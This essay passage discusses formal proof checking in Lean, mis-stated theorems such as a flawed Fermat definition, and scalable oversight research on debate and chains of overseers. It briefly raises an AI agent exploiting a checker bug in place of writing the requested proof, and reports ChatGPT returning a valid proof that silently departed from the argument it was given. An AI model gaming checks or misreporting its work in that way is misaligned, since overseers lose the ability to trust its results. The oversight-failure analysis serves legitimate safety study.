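Since then, Lean has gained checkers with their own consistency proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people had begun to worry that an AI agent would exploit a bug in a checker instead of writing the proof it was asked for. He has not yet seen an agent do this unless someone told it to.

### Proving the wrong thing

Better checkers don't help if the formal statement is wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. A hurried author might write it like this, with a mistake that Xena uses as a warning:

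```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n

theorem not_fermat : ¬ Fermat :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

In Lean, ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement called `Fermat` is false even though its definition looks right. The second part of the code proves this, and a checker should accept the proof. Anyone who read only the names would think that somebody had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

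The Riemann hypothesis was a fortunate case because its formal statement is short and uses definitions that experts had already examined. Statements about more elaborate objects can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means, and Xena reports having met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed it did.

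*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 formal problem statements and reports that contributors have fixed 291 that failed to capture the intended problem. Automatic provers regularly attempt the collection, and when one succeeds, it is usually because the statement was wrong. A surprisingly easy proof is therefore a warning, and failure to find a proof can be one too. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three false statements in its library of statistical learning theory that an AI agent had missed in several rounds of review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed bigger and bigger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable problems in a popular test for AI provers. Unprovable statements waste effort, but statements that are too easy are worse because proving one can be mistaken for solving the intended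 problem.

Sometimes nobody knows which statement was intended. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, proved Problem 124 from the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, confirmed in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question. But Erdős had also asked a harder version, and the proof appeared to establish nothing about it. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version both times and written the easier one by mistake, a possibility that no proof checker could confirm or rule out.

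The sensible division of labour is for people to read the statements and machines to check the proofs. Epoch AI divided the work this way for a benchmark of open problems. An AI system wrote formal statements for 17 of the problems, Bloom read each statement, and a program checks any proof that a model submits.

### A true theorem without a readable reason

People can now obtain formal proofs much faster than they can read them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and 13 million lines. That is more than a million lines a day, compared with about 25,000 per work-year for Kepler.

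A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the explanation published alongside it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave ChatGPT an argument with the wrong factors, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At *x* = 0 those factors give −1, while the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the written argument was sound. Bastounis and colleagues found more technical mismatches in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's argument,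 but they don't say the argument is wrong.

The certificate made the Riemann hypothesis certain, but as of 22 November nobody could follow the whole reason for it. Rubinstein had by then drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduced the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions but proved none of them outright.

Mathematicians can accept this for a while because a finished theorem never needs repair, but software does. seL4's maintainers need the kernel's invariants whenever they change it, so a proof that nobody understands would establish that the current version is correct but give them little help with the next one. They could ask an AI for a new proof after each change, which works as long as the AI succeeds and somebody can still say what the new version should do.

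### Work without an exact specification

Lean's certificate covers one output. Claude's next proof will need its own check, and the certificate is no evidence that Claude will give good advice about a contract. AI models have extended this kind of checking to some software, but only where somebody could write down the property to prove. Most of what people ask of AI has no such specification. A manager who asks for a plan to enter a new market can't have the plan checked this way, because there is no formal definition of a good plan, and the market's response may take years to appear.

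The manager has to judge the plan in some other way, and may know much less than the AI that wrote it. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that people who outsource a problem they don't understand usually fail, because they can't specify what they need or tell a real solution from one that only looks good. On this view, the client's own understanding limits the result, even when the worker is more capable.

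One of his examples is a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of a window, which draws warm outside air into the rest of the house through gaps around doors and windows. Buyers feel the cool air in front of the machine and give it good reviews because they don't know that they should measure the temperature in the other rooms, not because they are careless.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, took the opposite view in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most areas of life. For example, a company could not put as much effort into judging its employees' work as they put into doing it, yet companies still hire, promote and dismiss people, and get useful work from them. Patients also choose surgeons without being able to operate, and passengers fly in aircraft they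 could not design.

We can put the disagreement in Kernighan's terms. Suppose that judging a piece of work takes a fraction *c* of the ability needed to do it. A judge with ability *A* can then judge work of difficulty up to *A*/*c*. If *A* is 100 and *c* is 0.5, the limit is 200. If *c* is 1, as Wentworth fears for problems that people don't yet understand, the limit is 100, and hiring a better worker gains nothing. For a formal proof, *c* is tiny, apart from the work of reading the statement. Like Kernighan's *k*, *c* varies. It depends on the task and on what the judge has learned to look for. For example, a buyer who has heard about the air conditioner's flaw needs only a second thermometer to check for it.

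Employment is weaker evidence than it looks when mistakes stay hidden. Patients depend on hospital records, courts and the surgeons who examine candidates to judge surgery for them, and passengers depend on decades of crash investigations. These institutions work because some of the people judging the work are about as capable as those doing it, and because failures eventually become visible. The first condition would not hold for an AI more capable than every available judge, and the second may not hold for a task such as alignment research.

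A client who knew only enough to run the supplied tests would have accepted at least 100 of the 108 bad patches that programmers wrote in the trial by Böhme and colleagues. The reviewers were no more capable than the programmers, but they had the bug's history and a stricter standard, and they caught the bad patches. This supports Leike's side, provided that somebody pays for the review.

### How judges do as the gap grows

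A proof checker contains no mathematics beyond its rules, but it is just as accurate when a stronger mathematician writes the proof. Less formal judges may become less accurate as the work they check comes from stronger authors. One proposal for helping them is **debate**, in which two AI models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that the judge can see a flaw more easily when a debater points it out.

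Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debaters had read. Without help, AI judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. After reading a debate, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. These are large improvements, but the judges lacked information more than ability, and a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. This gave the judges an exact check on part of the evidence, which they would seldom have in a debate about a business plan.

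*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, measures what happens when the gap is in ability. It uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two players' ratings differ by *g* points, the weaker one's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(*g*/400)). That is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% at a gap of 200 and 9% at a gap of 400.

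Engels and colleagues had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side acts as overseer. In one, the overseer debates a stronger opponent before a judge. They fitted curves showing how a model's skill in each game rises with its general ability. The rules of the game matter as much as the gap in ability between the two sides, since a game that suits the overseer can make up for considerable weakness.

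They also studied a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Shorter steps are each safer, but the chain needs more of them, and every one must succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a game's rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage, that the total gap in strength is also 400 points, and that each step succeeds or fails independently.

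| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps work best here, but they help only modestly. If the rules gave the overseer no advantage, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps about 6%.

Engels and colleagues calculated from their measured curves that, at a gap of 400 points, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games. All four rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate is the best of these games for a weak overseer, but a method that fails about half the time is far too unreliable to use alone.

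The figures come from games with short rounds and clear winners, and from curves that may not hold for much stronger models. Real overseers can also take longer, run tests, consult several models or refuse work that they can't evaluate. But the researchers knew the right answer in each game, so they could tell when the overseer had failed. Someone overseeing a stronger model on a new problem often wouldn't have the right answer to check against.
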